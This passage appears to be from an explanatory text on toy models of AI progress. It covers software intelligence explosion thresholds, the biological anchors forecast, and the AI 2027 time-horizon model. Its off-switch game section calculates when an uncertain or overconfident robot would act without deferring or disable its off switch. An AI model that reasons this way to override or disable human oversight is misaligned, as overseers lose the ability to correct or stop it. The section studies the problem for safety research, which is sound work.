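| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | 3.5 | authors publishing |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | programming jobs and degrees |

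Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates. The chess figure has the best data behind it, because Stockfish's developers measure the gain in playing strength from every update and record every test. If the error in that estimate follows a bell curve, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 1 is about one in eight. For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI worked from a single average rate of progress over several years. None of those estimates exceeds 1 by a statistically significant margin.

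Some of the figures also measure the wrong thing. The relevant quantity in the model is the compute needed to run AI software, since reducing it lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The vision data measure the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the ratio for the whole American economy at about 0.25, and Eth and Davidson cite about 5 for the chips used in AI. The answer for AI software depends on which of these it resembles.

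Epoch AI concludes that the data do not provide strong evidence for an explosion from software alone. Eth and Davidson use much of the same data and find an explosion "at least decently likely", largely because they adjust the estimates. They raise them by up to a factor of two because improvements in training combine with improvements in how people use the trained model, and plausibly by another factor of two because software progress also brings new abilities, which efficiency figures miss. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips no longer grows in the scenario. The geometric mean of the final range is 1, so their central estimate is at the threshold for an explosion.

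### The missing input: chips for experiments

The toy model treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, and automating the thinking does not add the computing power that these experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

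We can add this to the model by splitting research effort into thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of thinking. AI now supplies L, so L grows in proportion to A, but C stays fixed. R then grows only as A^α, and progress accelerates only if α × λ exceeds β, which means the ratio λ/β must exceed 1/α instead of 1. If α is one third, the ratio must exceed 3, and only the two highest of the six estimates in the table do.

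Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make roughly this calculation. According to an automatically generated summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they use data from AI companies in which computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold, and they give computing power a weight of two thirds. On those figures research effort grew slightly faster than software, so the ratio is just below 1. Multiplying by one third, the share of effort that AI can expand, gives about 0.3. The two-thirds weight is also plausible because a company that spends its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to that input's weight, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models.

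Even this version may overstate AI's effect on research, because the formula lets thinking replace chips without limit. Epoch AI's seven million digital workers would be 700 times the present staff. They would multiply research effort by 700 if only thinking mattered, and by about 9 if thinking had a weight of one third. But if thinking and experiments complement each other, as in R = 1/(1/L + 1/C), and start out equal, then 700 times the thinking does not quite double research effort, and extra workers alone can never more than double it. Growth must then slow down eventually, whatever λ is.

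So the question becomes how well thinking can replace experiments, rather than what the returns to research are. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using changes in the relative prices of thinking and experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues called the attempt inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection and give several replies. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can learn from small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and favour methods that need little computing power.

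If the compute needed for each experiment fell in exact proportion as A rose, the number of experiments would grow in proportion to A, as thinking does. R would again be proportional to A, and the threshold would return to 1. This would remove the whole bottleneck, but only if researchers can learn what they need to know about large models from small experiments. An idea that has to be tested at the largest available scale takes as many chips to test as before.

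There is some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gundlach and others that put this progress at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. To show what could follow, they replace the usual assumption that capability is A × T, where T is training compute, with an extreme alternative, min(A, T) × T, in which the smaller of A and T is multiplied by T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to a million adds nothing. They also note that the same data could have another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because they had ever more chips, and would have found other methods without them.

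Training time could also slow the loop, since new models take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency could be split, making training three times faster and leaving a tenfold gain for improving the model.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include the weight of thinking in their ratio, so their figure is α × λ/β and isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 0.83. They put their figure between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, partly because they expect AI researchers to become smarter as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill's comparable figure is about a quarter of that median.

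Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates. This follows from the range alone, because they spread probability evenly over its logarithm, and 58% of the logarithmic distance from 0.4 to 3.6 lies above 1. With a range of 0.2 to 1.8, the same model would give 27%.

They also add a ceiling at the best software that is physically possible, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated AI researchers. The ratio falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If it starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of those doublings, and progress stops accelerating. With the ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, that happens after an improvement of less than fiftyfold. Progress would still be fast, because they expect full automation to initially speed up software research about eightfold. Their simulations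 give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress happens in one year, though they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Full automation is still to come, but partial automation has begun, and Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is already strong enough. Two of them work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they say they want to know whether to expect growth in AI capabilities to accelerate.

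Their estimate is that each point on Epoch AI's index makes research 9% more productive, short of the 15% needed. It comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up. Spreading a factor of 4 over 16 points gives 9% a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). Reaching 15% a point would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up.

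Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Engineering is also only one part of research, so a given speed-up in engineers' tasks raises total research output by less.

The average could also hide a recent change. Suppose all of the speed-up came in the last eight of the 16 points. A fourfold gain over eight points is 19% a point, which is above the threshold, though a twofold gain would still be only 9%. As evidence that AI's contribution is growing, Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. It is fair to read the average as "not yet self-sustaining", but the average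 is weak evidence about the latest models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds that a system can cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible.

Crossing it might not lead to lasting acceleration either. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) starts from the common remark that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit, and compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit when training requires two steps. If each accounts for half the cost and AI makes one a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Progress speeds up briefly, then stalls until AI can improve the other step.

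AI could also get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at other work. The loop would then be self-sustaining in the model's terms, but with little effect on the economy. But other loops could loosen the bottleneck that the fixed-hardware models assume. For example, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips.

Experiments could narrow some of this down. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

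### The off-switch game

The second toy model concerns a machine that can prevent people from switching it off. A machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Earlier researchers had tried to remove this reason by altering the machine's goal, and at best made it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that aims to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is.

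The robot has three options. It can act at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the switch. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

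Deferring wins by 4, the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot has a reason to keep the switch because it learns from the person's decision whether to act.

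Now let the person err at rate e, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one with that probability. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than 2 only while the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. A person who tosses a coin has an error rate of 0.5, so deferring is worth 1, and the robot does better by acting.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the robot's own error rate, since it would do harm 40% of the time if it acted. The same is true for other probabilities. If p is the chance that the action is good, acting is worth 10 × (2p − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (p − e), so deferring is better when e is less than 1 − p. As long as good and bad outcomes are equally large, the robot defers exactly when the person makes fewer mistakes than it would. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good defers only to someone who errs less than 5% of the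 time, and one that is certain defers only to someone who never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car is well informed about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The same reasoning would lead a machine to conclude that it should ignore the adults around it if it were far better informed than they are, or merely calculated that it was.

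### Ways to break the game

The robot decides whether to defer using its own probabilities, which its designers may get wrong. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but a design flaw makes the robot 99% sure that it is, and the person errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. Using the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. An off switch is largely meant to protect people from flaws like this one, which here removes the robot's reason to defer.

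Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave misspecified models for future work. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its reason to defer. But in their simulations it also made the robot less valuable to its owner, and the value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. So designers can't rely on extra uncertainty alone to make a robot safe, and companies selling robots have a commercial reason not to add it.

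The robot may also stop deferring if it has more time to learn. In the original game, it can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, study the person, and then decide for itself. If it then erred 10% of the time, this plan would be worth 6 − 1 = 5, while deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time would be worth 4. The robot would therefore disable the switch, even though it began uncertain and its only goal was to help.

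People can also err because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* covers the case where the players don't see everything. Suppose the robot has evidence that makes the action 90% likely to be good, but can't show it to the person, whose check is wrong 20% of the time. Deferring is worth 7 and acting is worth 8, so the robot would overrule even a perfectly rational person.

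The pattern of human error matters as well as its rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person errs 12% of the time when judging an action worth plus or minus 10, but 45% of the time when it is worth plus or minus 1. This favours having the robot defer to people when the stakes are highest. The assumption may be backwards for advanced AI, whose most consequential proposals could also be the hardest for people to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* calls both this assumption and the bell curve assumed for the robot's beliefs typically unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The result therefore isn't limited to convenient formulas, but the paper leaves open what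 values those statistics would have for a real machine and overseer.

Changing the assumptions in the two toy models shows that each result depends on a condition that is easy to miss. The software model depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, but it also needs thinking to be able to replace experiments. The off-switch game depends on whether the robot is uncertain, but it also needs the person to make fewer mistakes than the robot thinks it would make itself. Algebra can identify these assumptions but can't show that they are true, so a student who builds a toy model should finish by asking what measurement would settle the deciding assumption. For the software loop, a company could run the experiment now. For the off switch, the relevant error rate is that of people judging machines more capable than themselves, which tests with present systems can only approximate.

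## Dating advanced AI from computing power: the biological anchors model

Neither of those toy models gives a date, because that requires estimating how far away a level of AI is and how fast the field is approaching it. The best-known attempt is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra set out in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) while she was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI safety. She asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her median was around 2050, which many forecasters now think is too late. With six years of data on several of her inputs, forecasters can now work out which of them made the forecast late.

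### How much computing power it would take

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then estimated the year when somebody could pay for that much compute.

Nobody had trained a model with general intelligence, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that it is possible and estimated the compute from biology. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) goes through the arithmetic. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one operation, which gives 10^15 operations a second. Cotra guessed that engineers would do ten times worse than nature, so she estimated that the AI would need 10^16 operations a second.

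Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. The scaling laws of the time, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, implied about 10^14 data points. The computation needed for each data point depends on the horizon, H, which is the number of seconds of activity needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. H might be one second for playing a slot machine and ten years for starting a company.

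compute required = 10^16 × H × 10^14 = H × 10^30 operations

Cotra didn't know H, so she used three ranges, which make up three of her six anchors.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain, from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
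| Medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | all animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. Summaries of the report differ by a factor of ten on the sizes of the short and long horizons, and Epoch AI's summary swaps their weights.

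The evolution anchor multiplies 10^16 seconds by 10^20 animals by 10^5 operations a second, treating every animal as a nematode worm because other animals barely affect the total. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^9 seconds by a brain's 10^15 operations a second, which gives only 10^24 operations, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If that were enough, developers would have built transformative AI by accident, so Cotra raised the estimate to 10^28.

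### From a requirement to a date

Three trends make the required computation affordable over time. Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations, and she expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

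The table applies these trends to the medium-horizon anchor, with the requirement halving every two years and falling at most a thousandfold.

| Year | Largest budget | Operations it buys | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | $400 billion | 4 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

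With these central values, somebody can afford the run in about 2044. The 2045 budget is below the trend because spending has reached its limit.

The model produces probabilities because Cotra gave each anchor a wide distribution instead of a single value. For any year, the chance under one anchor is the share of its distribution that falls within the computing power developers can afford by then, and the overall chance is the weighted average across anchors. Suppose that in some year the share is 100% for the lifetime anchor, 80% for short-horizon, 50% for medium-horizon and genome, 10% for long-horizon and 0% for evolution. The overall chance is then 0.05 + 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.015, or about 43%.

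The full calculation gave a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also published more conservative and more aggressive settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability by 2036 as 2% under the conservative settings and 45% under the aggressive ones, compared with a best guess of 18%.

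In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI would transform the world once it could automate most AI research, an easier target than the full range of scientific work she had previously imagined. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

### How the inputs fared

Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He drew on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared Tom Davidson's takeoff model, a successor to Cotra's, with data from Epoch AI. Both models track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, because each year training compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

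Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, and Alexander credits them with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. They didn't account for training runs getting longer. They also expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the observed rate was about 200%.

Cotra warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had thought about this component least of the model's four main ones. Her main source was a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

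Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. Progress looks slow on easy tasks because researchers have already found most of the savings, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Progress at the frontier was much faster than the AlexNet data suggested, whereas Cotra had adjusted her estimate to be slower.

### Where the missing years came from

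A short calculation shows how much each error mattered. If the gap between today's effective compute and the requirement is G orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, then

years to close the gap = G ÷ log₁₀(g)

Alexander describes the distance as about 12 orders of magnitude. Cotra's trends for spending and price after 2025 multiply to compute growth of about 1.9-fold a year. Combining each growth rate for compute with each rate of algorithmic progress gives these times:

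| | Compute grows 1.9-fold a year | Compute grows 3.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 30% a year | 31 years | 18 years |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year | 16 years | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the top left cell gives 2051, almost exactly Cotra's median, and the bottom right gives 2032. Correcting algorithmic progress alone makes the date 15 years earlier, and correcting compute growth alone makes it 13 years earlier. So on her stated inputs, the slow growth of compute mattered nearly as much as the famous error in algorithmic progress. About seven of the 15 years came from her decision to lengthen the halving time, and about eight came from the image-classifier data.

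Alexander attributes more of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. He says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, a rate that would close the gap in 22 years. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate reduces that to 13 years. His 3.6-fold figure is higher than Cotra's later trends imply, perhaps because she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025 than after it. The constant rates in the table ignore both that early surge and the later limit on spending, so they are a better guide to the relative size of the errors than to dates.

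Two smaller problems also made the model's forecast late. The tenfold error in the 2020 price of computing delayed it by about two and a half years at the model's growth rate. The model also left out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research before transformative AI arrives. When Davidson added this feedback in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. One reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) calls the omission the main reason the forecast was too late. Alexander objects that the feedback has barely begun, so it can't explain why effective compute has already grown faster than expected. Both can be right, because transformative AI has not arrived and the forecast is late only compared with newer ones, many of which include the feedback.

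A trainee can also use the formula to decide where to spend research time. At the model's growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 2.6 years. Cotra would have had to misjudge the requirement by nearly six orders of magnitude to move the date as much as the error in algorithmic progress did. An error in a growth rate compounds for as long as the forecast runs, whereas an error in a starting level moves the date by a fixed number of years.

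This doesn't mean she was wrong to study the requirement. The horizon H could lie anywhere across nine orders of magnitude, a range that shifts the forecast by 23 years, and she named it as the largest source of uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that the technical reviewers also found it the most contentious part. But nobody knew how to measure H, whereas a few weeks of work on how fast the best AI systems were becoming more efficient might have changed the answer. An input deserves research time if it could plausibly change the output a lot and the research could narrow the input's range.

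Changing several inputs at once can hide how much a forecast depends on any one of them. In 2022 Alexander reweighted the anchors in Cotra's spreadsheet, cut the spending limit to a tenth, slowed economic growth, let hardware prices halve every 3.5 years instead of 2.5, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 18 months. The median moved only from 2052 to 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some changes pushed the date later and others pushed it earlier, so they partly cancelled out. His faster rate of algorithmic progress was also only 59% a year. Raising that input alone to 200% would have shown how much the median depended on it.

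A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, came closest to seeing the problem in advance. His main complaint, that the model relied on Moore's Law (the long-running fall in the cost of computing), turned out not to matter much. But he also argued that a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and cited Cotra's algorithmic progress figure as an example of her spending time on the wrong things. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noted that the model used single values for algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. It therefore left out the uncertainty in its growth rates and was overconfident. The model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as the median Alexander now considers current.

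### Yudkowsky's objection: brains may not constrain the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which Alexander quotes at length. The essay begins with a similar forecast from 1988, in which the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power, extrapolated the growth of computers, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 2008 computers reached the power Moravec had expected, but human-level AI did not follow.

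Cotra answers that Moravec counted the compute needed to run such a system but forgot the much larger amount needed to train it. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more fundamental. The brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because we know that chips and neurons use energy in very different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that we miss this only because we understand neither the brain's algorithms nor those of future AI. In his view, combining these two unknowns gives no information.

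Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once they are as big as the Moon. Assuming that ships double in length every 18 years from 1858, the Victorian predicts that this will happen in 2052.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a steady halving of the compute required could represent algorithmic progress. If it halves every two to three years, methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so 2006 methods with fifty times the compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was clearly false, because new methods do things that old ones can't do at any realistic scale. He expected more such shifts and thought they would, on balance, bring AI sooner than Cotra's date.

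The replies mostly defended compute as the main driver of progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had advised Cotra, cited an experiment with chess programs. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computing power than the winner. With modern hardware, it would have needed to spend over 1,000 times less. This suggests that hardware mattered more, but Christiano added that software matters more if the target is the playing strength of 2015, which the old programs basically couldn't reach with more computing power.

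The AlexNet data have the same problem. Progress looks slow and steady when measured against an old standard, but it can be enormous against a new one. Yudkowsky's objection therefore identified a weakness in the input that later proved wrong, although he thought a better value for it would not fix the model.

Yudkowsky's expectation of a new kind of AI was less well supported. Alexander argues that effective compute has remained a good measure of progress and that nothing since 2020 has broken with deep learning. He sees test-time compute, which means letting a model do more computation while it works on an answer, as the closest thing to a break. It sped up progress around 2024, but he thinks the effect is too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude. Some of Alexander's critics reply that this is exactly the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind, because it improved AI without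 larger training runs and Cotra's model did not account for it.

### Karnofsky's reply: a bound instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one gigantic run of trial and error, and said that the model ignored factors almost certain to matter. He valued the model as a way to bound timelines. If its trends held, by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone might think necessary, and they would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore find it at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

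His own probability for 2036 was at least 10%, and he had little sympathy for anyone above 50%. For 2060 it was 50%, and he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%. For 2100 it was two thirds, and he could sympathise with anything from one third to 90%.

The argument supports the first two ranges better than the third. Plentiful computing power is a reason to doubt that AI will arrive much later than some date, but it can't show that AI won't arrive sooner, since a better method might need far less computing power. Later evidence has also weakened the upper limit for 2036 the most. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the estimate was 2030.

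A bound is also easy to misuse as a forecast. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky claimed that a median of about 30 years had effectively controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. A researcher who had worked at an institute it funded agreed that this fairly described the organisation's view around 2020, but thought it made little difference to technical grants. He said funders and researchers mostly plan for short timelines anyway, because they have more influence over what happens if advanced AI arrives soon.

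### One bad input, or a bad method?

Alexander's retrospective partly defends the model. With two growth rates corrected, its forecast would have seemed prescient six years later, so he concludes that the structure was sound and that one badly estimated input can ruin a good model. He also finds that the anchors mattered less than the controversy about them suggests, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel and keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

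His critics see that cancelling as a warning. Averaging estimates reduces random error only if each estimate has some connection to the truth, and the critics doubt that counting the computations of nematodes has any. If the extreme anchors are meaningless, they balance only by luck, and the procedure that produced them gives no reason to trust the middle one.

Another reply was that the conclusion may have come before the parameters. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure to reach a respectable date might have led her to adjust something else. There is no direct evidence of this, but the model was flexible enough to allow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led a rival forecasting effort, recalls replacing the values in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he believed and getting a median of about 2030. One critic asked why he didn't then admit that the intuition came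 first and the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that they still played a central part.

The evidence so far supports Alexander on the growth of effective compute, but the anchors remain untested. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so we don't know whether training one takes 10^28 operations or 10^41. Crox's result of 2030 is not independent confirmation either, because many current forecasters look at the same trends in computing power. Some forecasters have replaced the anchors. The AI Futures Project, for example, still measures progress in effective compute but bases the requirement on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

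Trainees can guard against fitting a model to a conclusion by writing down a range and a reason for each input before they calculate the output. If they later change an input, they should record whether they did so because of new evidence or because they disliked the date the model produced.

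## Dating advanced AI from the length of tasks it can do: the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project replaces the biological anchors with the length of tasks AI can do, which researchers can already measure. In April 2025 the group, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, depending on government policy, may then kill everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. A timelines model supported the story's dates. Its code was public, so outsiders could work out which assumptions led to 2027.

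### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

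*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) took its starting data from METR's first report on the measure. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three and a half months since the start of 2024, although few models had come out in that period. The 80% horizon had doubled at nearly the same rate but was about a fifth as long. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls straight lines on graphs a great place for a forecast to start.

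An AI with a long horizon on these tasks can't necessarily do every job of that length. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. The people METR timed were also not top experts and had not seen the tasks before, so they took longer than an expert doing familiar work would.

### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task in AI research. Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. These are the main inputs to the simpler of their two methods:

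| Input | Central estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in early 2025 | 15 minutes | none |
| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

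A year here means 2,000 hours of work. Lifland thought an AI able to do six months of real work would be enough, but he set the requirement at ten years because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length.

Going from 15 minutes to ten working years is a factor of 80,000, or 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these would take 73 months, so AI would reach the required horizon in 2031. Jurkovic's requirement is ten doublings away, which would take 45 months, until the end of 2028. The model's dates are earlier because its doublings speed up, for two reasons.

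### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the same probability to ordinary exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. If the first doubling takes T months, then

time for n doublings = T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10 × T × (1 − 0.9^n)

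As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 5 months, the horizon exceeds any given length within 50 months. With the model's value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028.

The next table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's required horizon when successive doublings shorten by different amounts.

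| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to 1.5 months | Months to 10 years | Months to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of 80. That difference shifts the forecast date by 28 months with steady doubling, but by less than eight on the 10% curve. Changing the percentage from 5% to 15% has a much larger effect, bringing Lifland's date forward by almost two years.

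titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived the curve's equation himself because the write-up gave only a verbal description. He is a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. When he asked the equation for the horizon in 2030, it returned a complex number, because by then the curve had already passed infinity. Another critic, a Reddit user, changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. On the 10% curve this adds 36 doublings but only about eight months. In the full simulation, which also includes the slower curves, the most likely date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

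### Research that speeds itself up

The doublings also speed up because AI helps with AI research. Lifland assumed that AI already multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1, and that a superhuman coder would multiply it by 8.5. The program gradually raised the multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5 as AI approached the requirement. It then averaged the multiplier with 1, on the assumption that growth in computing power accounts for half of progress and does not speed up.

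This roughly halves the forecast time. On the 10% curve, Lifland's 37 months plus 4 for cost and speed make 41 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the program compresses into about 21. In the exponential case, it compresses 77 months into about 40, so growth there is also faster than exponential in calendar time. Across all the simulations, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

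He put more weight on a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI will roughly match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as working with large codebases and without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to 43 months, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 75 months for the same gaps. Lifland's median under this method was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032.

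### What titotal found

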